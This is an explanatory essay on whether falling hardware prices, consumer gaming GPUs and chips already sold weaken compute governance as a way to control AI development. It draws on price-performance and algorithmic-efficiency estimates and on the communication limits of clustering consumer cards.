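# Falling hardware costs and the spread of AI chips as an objection to compute governance, 2021–2023

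## Why computer chips were proposed as a point of control

Compute governance is a family of proposals for steering the development of artificial intelligence by having governments monitor, restrict or allocate access to computing power. The proposals focus on computer chips because training the most capable AI models takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and officials can count chips, unlike ideas. Policy researchers worked out most of the case between 2020 and 2023. The United States acted on a related line of thought in October 2022, when it cut off sales of high-performance chips to China, though its stated reasons were not specific to AI.

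From early on, critics of the proposal have objected that chips get cheaper, gaming computers contain similar chips to those used for AI, and buyers around the world already own a great many AI chips. A government that controls new AI chips may therefore hold other developers back for only a few years, or not at all. Whether that follows depends on the meaning of a few technical terms and of the claim that advanced AI is "within reach".

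### Compute and its price

Current AI models are neural networks, which contain a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the network performs well on its training examples. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference, and a single use takes far less computation than training did. "Compute" can refer to the computation in either, but in this debate it nearly always means the arithmetic in the final training run.

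Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In his four-part series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim, an engineer who turned to AI policy, compared the number of operations to a distance and a chip's FLOP per second (FLOP/s) to the speed of a vehicle, which determines how long the trip takes. The two abbreviations look almost alike, but any estimate that confuses them is meaningless.

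Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. He rated the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so ten H100s could do that training in about a year. Google's PaLM, from 2022, needed roughly eight times as much computation, or 82 chips for a year. Shavit projected that a trillion-parameter model trained on the recipe that was then standard would need about 4,000 chips for a year. These figures assume that each chip runs at its full rated speed, which it rarely does, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Ajeya Cotra, who published a forecast of AI timelines in 2020, assumed that a training run gets about a third of the rated speed, which would triple each of these chip counts.

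Using a dataset of 57 models, Heim and his collaborators found that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. OpenAI's earlier analysis, which stopped in 2018, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Heim warned that the dataset was incomplete and that most entries were estimates, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact rate. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from faster chips.

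Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. If it doubles, the same run costs half as much in chips. The measure is convenient but somewhat crude. As Heim pointed out, it usually leaves out electricity and engineers' time, and it uses the manufacturer's peak speed without adjustment. It also doesn't account for how fast chips can pass data to each other, so ten chips rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion when combined.

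### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

Communication between chips also distinguishes the two kinds of hardware that matter here. Both descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing images takes many small, independent calculations, so a GPU does them at the same time. Training a neural network also takes many calculations that can be done this way. In 2012 the image-recognition system AlexNet showed how useful GPUs could be for AI, and researchers have relied on them and similar chips since.

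A consumer GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, goes into a gaming computer and mostly works alone. A data-centre AI chip, such as Nvidia's A100 or H100 or Google's TPU, is designed for large clusters. The difference matters because a large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. Engineers split the model's weights across many chips, which have to exchange results after every small adjustment before any of them can continue. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can exchange data, and when it is too low, even fast processors sit idle while they wait for results.

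The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* lists Nvidia's data-centre chips from the V100 (2017) through the A100 (2020) to the H100 (2022). Heim noted that from the V100 to the A100, Nvidia concentrated on doubling the speed of the links between chips and of the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, and barely improved performance on ordinary high-precision arithmetic. Data-centre chips also differ from gaming chips in price. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk on regulating AI through chips, whose author worked at the AI company Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, put the price of one A100 or H100 at $10,000 to $40,000. It described gaming chips as "similarly powerful", with lower interconnect bandwidth. This makes it harder to justify regulating data-centre chips but not gaming chips, because the distinction then depends entirely on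 the links.

### The case for chips

Training an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *AI Chips* (2020), a report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for control, which leaves hardware. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it for free, whereas a chip is in one place at a time and making another takes a factory. *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), an article on competition law by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua in Verfassungsblog, says that an advanced chip factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build.

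The fact that chips are physical objects would be of little use for control unless serious AI work required the newest and most specialised ones. CSET estimated that the same AI application costs tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose ones. A year later, Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, gave figures by chip generation, which the industry labels in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer chips. A country that lost access to chips at 16 nanometres and below would pay five times as much for its computing as a buyer of 5-nanometre chips, then the best available. With a cut-off at 28 nanometres it would pay thirteen times as much, and at 45 nanometres twenty-five times. These added costs would not make AI training impossible, but they would make it expensive for a developer to keep pace with rivals on better hardware. CSET's claim was about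 staying at the frontier, which it called "virtually impossible" without state-of-the-art chips.

The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated in a few countries. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) analyzed chip production by segment and estimated that American firms contributed 39% of the supply chain's total value, firms from allied countries and regions 53%, and Chinese firms 6%. They called an item a chokepoint for China if advanced chip production requires it and only the United States and its allies make it. The clearest example is the machine that prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Only three firms ran state-of-the-art chip factories in 2021: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A few governments acting together could therefore decide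 who gets the most advanced chips.

Khan's concern was China rather than AI laboratories in general. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep China dependent on imported chips, then refuse chips to military and other worrying users while allowing ordinary commercial sales. Chokepoints suit this strategy well because a state that wants to build its own chip industry has to buy machines it cannot make. They are less help in stopping a company or a criminal group from acquiring a few thousand finished chips. A government can use them to identify where new chips come from, but someone then has to track the chips.

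Heim's series argued more broadly for compute as a tool of AI governance. He argued that three features might make compute easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. The hardware takes up physical space, often in buildings the size of football fields. It uses large amounts of energy, and water for cooling. Its supply chain runs through few firms. He added that compute is the easiest input to measure, since more of it tends to mean a more capable system, whereas data and algorithms vary in quality along many dimensions. He also thought governance researchers were closer to agreeing on what to do with compute, which was to limit less cautious actors' access to it, than on any other intermediate goal. Heim called the work exploratory and based it on roughly 300 hours of research. His passage on governance is short, and closer to a motivation for a research field than to a worked-out policy.

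Heim also noted that chip controls affect the training of a model but do little about copies of it. Inference takes much less compute than training, so someone who steals a finished model can run it on modest hardware.

By 2023 the idea had reached general readers. The Asterisk essay proposed a registry of advanced chips, on the grounds that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make them and that manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove. Owners of large quantities of chips would register big training runs in advance and show that the resulting models met safety standards. The essay presented this as the lighter option because the rules would apply only to the handful of companies that could afford such runs, and not to small academic projects and start-ups. The rules would stay that narrow only while runs of that size remained expensive.

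Shavit's paper of March 2023 set out the most detailed scheme of the period. He wanted governments to be able to verify that no company or other government was using large numbers of data-centre chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. He left open what the rules should be, but they might concern the total FLOP, the kind of training data, or the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. His precedent was nuclear non-proliferation, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs and inspectors have to establish which. The scheme would act at the chip, at the data centre and in the supply chain. It would leave personal computers alone, because policing them would mean surveillance of private citizens. Shavit accepted that, with this hardware unmonitored, the scheme could not detect training runs below a certain size.

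### The objection, and three meanings of "within reach"

The introduction to a 2023 80,000 Hours interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, gives the simplest version of the doubt, which is that uranium is scarce while computer chips are everywhere. The literature on compute governance contains three more specific versions, each directed at a different premise of the case for compute governance.

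Falling prices threaten the premise that a dangerous training run needs a conspicuous amount of money and hardware. The Asterisk essay estimates that GPT-3 probably cost between $4 million and $12 million to train when it came out, and that the same training would cost under $1 million in 2023. Consumer hardware threatens a second premise, that AI training depends on a separate class of chip. If enough gaming cards can do the work, even inefficiently, a registry of A100s and H100s would miss that training. Chips already sold also threaten the premise that regulating a few suppliers is enough to control supply, because export rules and new security features don't affect a chip that left the factory in 2021. Shavit put the number of AI chips already sold in the hundreds of thousands.

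All of these arguments end with the claim that advanced AI is coming within reach of many actors, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that a *fixed capability* gets cheaper, so that next year more people can train a model as good as this year's. It can mean that a *fixed number of FLOP* gets cheaper, so that more people can afford a run of, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, regardless of how capable the resulting model is. Or it can mean that the *current frontier* comes within reach, so that more people can train a model as good as the best one at the time.

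The three can come apart by several orders of magnitude, as the rates in Heim's series show. Cotra assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. A study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that better algorithms halved the compute for a given score in image recognition every 16 months. The compute in the largest runs, again, doubled every 6.2 months. Take a run at the frontier that costs $1 million and carry these rates forward five years:

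- The same number of FLOP costs a quarter as much, or $250,000.
- The same capability gains from cheaper FLOP and from better algorithms together, and costs about $19,000. (Cotra expected slower algorithmic progress, with a halving time of two to three years. That gives $45,000 to $80,000.)
- A run at the new frontier uses about 800 times as many FLOP and costs around $200 million.

This calculation uses assumed rates and is not a forecast. The image-recognition result may not carry over to language models, and Heim thought that the growth in spending could not last. But the direction of each change does not depend on these details. As long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows faster than price-performance, the frontier can get more expensive every year even as falling prices make an old model available to many people.

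The strength of this objection to compute governance depends on whether the concern is a fixed capability, the frontier, or a fixed number of FLOP. The objection is strongest for a fixed capability, because two trends lower the cost of reaching it at once. One example is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities without human help, which Shavit thought criminals might soon get from AI models. The objection is weaker if the concern is the newest and largest models, which show abilities that nobody predicted and that society has had no time to adapt to. Cheaper chips do not by themselves bring that frontier any closer to a small actor. A fixed number of FLOP matters in practice because a regulator can write it into law as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. As prices fall, a fixed threshold will cover more and more developers, while the models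 just below it improve.

Shavit distinguished between rules on training runs of a fixed capability and rules on runs near the frontier. As chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, he wrote, verifying the first kind of rule takes more and more chip inspections, whereas runs near the frontier should stay detectable with few. CSET's claim about the cost of older chips was also about keeping up with the frontier, so it isn't refuted by the fact that GPT-3 has become cheap to reproduce. That fact would, however, seriously undermine any promise that chip controls would keep models like GPT-3 in a few hands.

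## The objection from falling prices

A developer can outlast compute governance by waiting for chips to improve, without smuggling them or wiring gaming cards together. Chips have delivered more performance per dollar for decades, and AI regulators cannot stop this because competition for gamers and cloud companies drives it. If the chips for a dangerous training run cost $100 million today and price-performance doubles every two years, the same run costs $10 million in under seven years and $1 million in a little over thirteen. That puts it within reach of a great many organisations, rather than the very few that can spend $100 million on one experiment. The run also needs fewer chips as hardware improves, which makes it easier to hide.

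This argument does not depend on progress in algorithms. It applies to any capability that can be reached with a fixed number of FLOP, but not to the frontier. How soon it matters depends on how long hardware performance per dollar takes to double, which nobody knew very well before 2022. That year Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, collected earlier estimates for GPUs that ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. At those rates, a hundredfold fall in cost would take between ten and almost thirty years.

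### The trend up to 2021

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made their own measurement. They merged two existing lists of graphics processors (GPUs), one of 223 models and one of 413, and removed the duplicates. They also dropped all models from before 2006, partly because older GPUs could not do general-purpose computing and partly because the old data looked suspect to them. They then fitted an exponential trend to the price-performance of the remaining 470 models, which came from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

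Across all 470 GPU models, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 8.2 years. The doubling time is very close to the 2.5 years Cotra assumed in her forecast. The rate is far slower than "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, under which GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also looked at the GPUs that AI researchers use. An earlier survey of 75 papers on milestone models had identified 42 such GPUs, 26 of which were in the dataset. Price-performance for these doubled every 2.07 years, but they put little weight on the difference because the interval was wide (1.54 to 3.13 years) and the laboratories may have become richer. If a laboratory buys a mid-range card in 2012 and the best one on the market in 2020, its purchases improve faster than the hardware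 does. When they took only the best-value card of each month, the doubling time was longer, at 2.95 years. They settled on about 2.5 years as the most reliable figure and called two years too aggressive. Anyone who argues from a two-year doubling is therefore using the figure most favourable to the objection, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered less reliable.

### Shorter numbers

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to about seven significant digits. Neural networks mostly don't need that much precision, and many train about as well with 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Since 2017 Nvidia has added "tensor cores" to its chips, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and work mainly in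 these short formats.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measured this using a dataset of 47 AI accelerators. Their price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.1 years, much as before. But the same chip ran on average about 5 times faster with Nvidia's shortened 32-bit format on tensor cores, 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers and 13 times faster with 8-bit integers. For the H100, the speedups were 7, 15 and 30 times. Peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of improvement at that rate.

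A trend line in 32-bit arithmetic therefore understates how much cheaper AI training became in the years when developers switched formats. The switch does not imply a faster underlying trend, because a developer can go from 32 bits to 16 only once. Moving to 8 or 4 bits brings further gains, but these are limited by the number of bits left to remove. Shorter numbers also reduce accuracy, which is why training often uses longer numbers than inference does.

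### What a dollar has bought since 2023

A newer series from Epoch AI, published in 2026, divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. Chips that sell more therefore count for more, rather than each model counting once. The series also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits shows no gain. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years.

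That growth was very uneven. The figure rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then began to double annually as spending moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Over the same period, Epoch estimates, the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 to $26,000. The chip on sale in 2023 therefore barely got cheaper, and buyers got more for their money mainly because Nvidia released a better one. The better chip also costs more. Nvidia's GB300 is about 5.5 times as expensive, after inflation, as its P100 was in 2016, and roughly 200 times as powerful.

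Export rules bear on the objection because the savings come with new chips, which the rules restrict. Nvidia designed the H20 largely for buyers whom American rules barred from buying its better chips. In Epoch's series, the H20 delivered about a third as much computing performance per dollar as an H100, both when it appeared in early 2024 and in late 2025. By late 2025, a GB300 delivered seven times as much per dollar as the H20. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the gap between the H20 and Nvidia's best chip at about five times. They calculated that the gap shrank to 2.6 times after the United States agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200. A developer subject to such rules has to wait for the rules to change as well as for hardware to improve, unless it rents chips in another country.

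Del Sozzo and colleagues collected 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released up to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% in 32-bit, or by 49.7% and 39.6% if the work can use a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut, the measurements compare as follows:

| Source | Chips | Weighting | Arithmetic | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | each model once | 32-bit | 2.46 years |
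| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI research | each model once | 32-bit | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | best-value GPU of each month | each model once | 32-bit | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI accelerators with prices | each model once | 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | each model once | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | each model once | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
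| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | by spending | adjusted for bits | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ less than they seem to. Epoch's newest, 1.7 years, has an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the older estimate of 2.07. Extrapolating the newer figure very far would be rash because it covers just twelve quarters, beginning in a lull and ending with a new generation of chips. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outsider would pay.

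Del Sozzo and colleagues also explain why their 16-bit figure is higher than the 30% a year in Epoch's earlier work. Epoch included many chips that few AI developers use, and it tracked tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two in one series, arguing that they compete for the same space on the chip, so the arrival of tensor cores appears in their data as growth. Which method gives the better forecast depends on whether something like tensor cores is introduced again. Their price data are also unreliable, because Nvidia publishes no official retail price for its top chips and large customers negotiate in private. The study left out about a third of the GPUs because it had no price for them.

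All of these figures use peak speed, which has improved faster than memory. In the same Nvidia data, the amount of memory a dollar buys grew by about 9% a year, and the speed at which the chip can read from it by about 8%, so these double only every eight or nine years. To the extent that memory limits training speed, training gets cheaper more slowly than the table implies.

### The price of GPT-3

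The cost of a fixed-size training run after t years is its starting cost times 2^(−t/d), where d is the doubling time of price-performance. A tenfold fall takes 3.32 doublings. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020. If price-performance doubles every 2.07 years, a tenfold fall takes 6.9 years, and the same run would cost $0.46 million around 2027. A doubling time of 2.46 years moves the date to 2028 or 2029, and one of 1.7 years moves it to about the start of 2026.

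One can check this against chip prices. Training GPT-3 would take a single H100 about 30 years at a third of its rated speed. If a buyer paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and wrote it off over two years, as Epoch's 2023 study does, the run would use up about $450,000 worth of chips. By this measure, the price had already fallen tenfold by 2023. The comparison is not quite fair, since the original $4.6 million was a rental price that included the rest of the data centre and the provider's profit. Still, seven years seems more likely to be too long than too short for this run.

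Better algorithms make the cost fall much faster. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. They thought 44 might well be too low, because it leaves out progress that makes a task possible for the first time. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and got a halving time of nine months. At that rate, algorithms contribute 1/0.75, or 1.33, halvings of the cost per year, and hardware adds 1/2.07, or 0.48. The total is 1.82 halvings a year, slightly more than a quarter of it from hardware, so the tenfold fall takes 1.8 years instead of 6.9.

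The best-documented price drop fits this quite well. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, hardware progress at the 2.07-year rate would have cut $1,000 to about $260. Adding the nine-month halving gives about $6.50. The match is partly luck, since the starting figure is only a lower bound, but there is little doubt that software accounted for most of the drop. Language models seem to show the same pattern. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price, when two years of hardware progress would only have halved it. Mosaic sold training services, however, so it had a strong incentive to advertise a low price.

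Falling hardware prices alone erode control, but slowly, since each tenfold drop takes most of a decade. Faster erosion comes mostly from better algorithms, which chip controls do not affect. A compute threshold therefore lasts longer than a rule meant to keep a particular capability from most people, because the cost of reaching the threshold falls only with hardware prices, while the cost of the capability falls with both hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

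### How fast algorithms improve

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed over 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which is close to the image figure, but the 90% interval ran from 2 to 22 months.

Later estimates have not narrowed the range. Anson Ho, the study's first author, reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He acknowledged that the evidence is poor. One critic had shown that the growth rate in Ho's own study might be up to nine times too high. Methods that fit a line through a handful of models can also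 be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after the comparable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute, which projects to a 244-million-fold improvement over a year. A simpler comparison is between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho used comparisons like this to derive a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

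The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, is at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, which is exactly the quantity that matters for diffusion. It arrives at 60 times a year when the author weights the levels by judgement, and about 16 times at the median. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6 times a year, though he holds the training data and the size of the model fixed and so leaves out gains from better data. With hardware doubling every 2.07 years, these rates give very different answers:

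| Improvement from algorithms | Time until a fixed capability costs a tenth | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.9 years | 100% |
| 1.6 times a year (Gundlach) | 2.9 years | 42% |
| halving every 9 months (image recognition) | 1.8 years | 27% |
| halving every 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 years | 24% |
| 10 times a year (Ho's guess in 2026) | 10 months | 13% |
| 60 times a year (MIRI) | 6 months | 8% |

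Even on the lowest estimate, algorithms contribute more than hardware does. It is hard to be confident about more than that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three published figures that all imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, but they measure different things. One is the result from Ho and colleagues, and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which covers the cost of running models rather than training them. In that paper, the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 3.

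Some of the measured savings also depend on other people's large models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a big one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A small developer can save money this way only if someone else has already paid to train the larger model and made it available.

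A more basic doubt is whether small developers get these gains at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. After adding other improvements from the literature, the researchers could explain a reduction of less than a factor of 100 for small models, whereas the results of Ho and colleagues implied a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

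The rest, they argue, comes from two changes that save compute mainly at large scale. The bigger one was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network for text, to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they estimate a total saving of 3,360 times, including a factor of 352 from the Transformer.

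If this is right, it weakens the software half of the objection in two ways. First, people who train small models have gained far less from a decade of research than the usual figures suggest. Second, GPT-3 was a Transformer, so the largest saving had already been made by 2020. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves less than a factor of ten for all other improvements, some of which GPT-3 also had. That is still a real reduction, but no one should expect it to repeat every year.

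However, the evidence for this is thin. Ho points out that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions concern models at 10²³, and the experiments barely cover improvements in training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large clusters because their employers were building them. In that case, developers with little compute might find different algorithms, and the past advantage of scale would be weaker evidence of what they could achieve.

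### What chip prices leave out

The price of chips is only part of the cost of training a model. Epoch AI's 2026 series covers only the accelerator, not the server around it. A large training run also needs fast links between servers, cooling, and replacements for failed parts. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that some chips with excellent price-performance have links too slow or too unreliable for an industrial cluster, and that there was little public data on the cost of power, cooling and repairs. List prices are also relevant only if a buyer can get the chips, and according to Epoch AI, demand still exceeds supply.

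Power is a serious constraint on a frontier data centre, but not on someone repeating GPT-3. Thirty H100s drawing 700 watts each for a year use about 184,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $18,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled that, the electricity would cost less than a tenth of the $450,000 for the chips.

Engineers, unlike chips, do not get cheaper every two years. Five engineers paid $200,000 each, for example, cost $1 million a year, which is more than the chips for a GPT-3-sized run. Pilz and colleagues warn that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem and that access to compute does not guarantee a powerful model. Published costs also tend to cover only one successful run, leaving out failed attempts and earlier experiments. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good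 at small scale and then fail at large scale, which a developer finds out only by paying for the larger test.

Latecomers avoid some of the cost of staff and failed runs because they can follow a published recipe and avoid mistakes that others have described. But as chips get cheaper, staff and failed runs make up more of the total cost, so the cost of repeating an old model falls more slowly than the cost of its compute. This makes little difference to a company that already employs a training team, but a small group that has to hire one may be able to afford the chips several years before it can afford the model.

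## The objection from gaming cards and other consumer hardware

A developer that waits for prices to fall still buys the kind of chip that governments want to control. It could instead train on hardware that few people propose to control and anyone can buy in a shop, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers or the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. How far it would get depends on whether large training runs need data-centre chips or engineers just find them easier to use.

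### Necessary or merely convenient

Jan Hendrik Kirchner made this argument in March 2022, a year before Shavit's paper. He complained that proposals for compute governance consistently relied on the simplifying assumption that research on advanced AI requires leading-edge, specialised chips. Kirchner didn't dispute CSET's estimate that such chips are far more efficient than general-purpose ones. But although most leading research uses specialised hardware, that doesn't show it has to. AI chips are efficient because they give up flexibility to multiply large blocks of numbers in parallel. If researchers found a training method that needed less of this multiplication, a policy based on the supply of AI chips could fail.

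His evidence was SLIDE, a program that trains neural networks on a CPU, the general-purpose processor found in every computer. In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) aimed to avoid the unnecessary computation in standard training. A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by its own weights and passes on a single number. For any one training example, many of these numbers are too small to affect the result much. Standard software computes all of them anyway, because a GPU processes a complete block of numbers very quickly.

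SLIDE finds the neurons that matter for each example without computing the others. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which turns a long list of numbers into a short code so that similar lists tend to get the same code. Before training starts, the program computes a code for each neuron's weights and stores the neuron in a table under that code. For each new example, it computes the code of the layer's input and looks up the neurons stored under it. These neurons are likely to respond strongly because their weights resemble the input. The program computes only these neurons, treats the rest as zero, and then adjusts only the weights that connect active neurons. If 1% of the neurons in each layer are active, it adjusts one weight in 10,000.

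On a dataset of Amazon product recommendations, SLIDE trained a network in one hour on 44 CPU cores, while standard software on Nvidia's V100 took three and a half hours. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output layer with one neuron for each of 670,091 products. Over 99% of the computation took place in the output layer, where SLIDE computed only about 3,000 neurons per example. The task suited SLIDE unusually well, because few networks have so much of their computation in one layer.

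Kirchner also cited a follow-up paper, *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues, 2021), and reported a speedup of up to seven times. That number compares the improved program with the old one on the same CPU. Compared with the V100, the improved program was between 2 and 15.5 times as fast, depending on the dataset and the CPU. However, the faster of the two CPU machines had 112 cores, the V100 was a 2017 chip, and Daghaghi and colleagues did not investigate whether the same algorithm would speed up a GPU. The largest network they trained had 249 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Researchers from Intel, which sells CPUs, co-wrote both papers.

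Kirchner thought that CPUs would probably not make a comeback. The method needs each example to activate only a few neurons, and network designs differ in how far they meet this condition. The hashing function also has to suit the data, and it was unclear whether the technique would work across a very large system. After three years the method had not been widely adopted, whereas the Transformer had spread to almost every area of AI in about that time. The CPU machine also cost no less than the GPU it outperformed.

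His doubts have held up so far. Sparse activity did become common in large models, but in a form that suits data-centre chips. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, such as DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each piece of text passes through only a few of the network's many separate blocks. This saves computation, but the arithmetic inside each block is as dense as before. The blocks also sit on different chips, which adds traffic between chips and makes fast links more important. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, DeepSeek had to limit how many servers each piece of text could visit because its chips had slower links than usual.

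### Why large runs use data-centre chips

Gaming cards are a more serious alternative than CPUs because they are already good at the arithmetic that neural networks use. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, which describes software for training language models on such cards, compared an H100 with an RTX 4090:

| | H100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 165 trillion FLOP/s |
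| Memory | 80 GB | 24 GB |
| Speed of reading from memory | 3,300 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| Power | 700 watts | 450 watts |
| Price | $30,000 | $2,000 |

The gaming card is 2.5 times as fast per dollar as the H100. Six of them match the rated speed of one H100 and cost $12,000 instead of $30,000, but they draw 2,700 watts instead of 700. Shavit gives energy efficiency as one reason why organisations prefer data-centre chips. However, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 2,000 watts cost about $1,750 a year, so the $18,000 saved on hardware would cover the extra electricity for about ten years. Power matters more to a company building a large cluster, which may be unable to get four times as much electricity at one site.

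The main obstacle is the links. The simplest way to share a training run among many chips is to give each chip a copy of the model and a different portion of the training data. Each chip works out how every weight should change, and this list of corrections is called the gradient. The chips then average their gradients, so that all copies of the model stay identical, and begin the next step. A model with 10 billion parameters has 10 billion numbers in its gradient, which at two bytes each come to 20 GB. Sending that once takes:

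- about 0.02 seconds between two H100s, at 900 GB/s;
- about 0.3 seconds between two RTX 4090s, at 64 GB/s;
- 160 seconds over a home internet connection of one gigabit per second, which is an eighth of a gigabyte.

These are lower limits, because the usual way of averaging sends about twice that amount over each link. A training step in a data centre can take less than a second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds per step slows training substantially, and a delay of 160 seconds leaves the chip idle more than 99% of the time. Most homes also upload far more slowly than a gigabit per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as typical and calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in this way would take about 5,000 years.

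Limited memory makes the problem worse. The weights of a 10-billion-parameter model fill 20 of the RTX 4090's 24 GB, which leaves too little room for the gradient, so the model has to be spread over several cards. Engineers can put different layers on different chips, or split the multiplications inside a layer, which requires the chips to exchange results within every layer. Avraham and colleagues explain that engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, inside a single server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, compared with tens between servers. Recent gaming cards lack the direct link inside the server, so Schultheis and Alistarh had to route the traffic through the computer's main memory.

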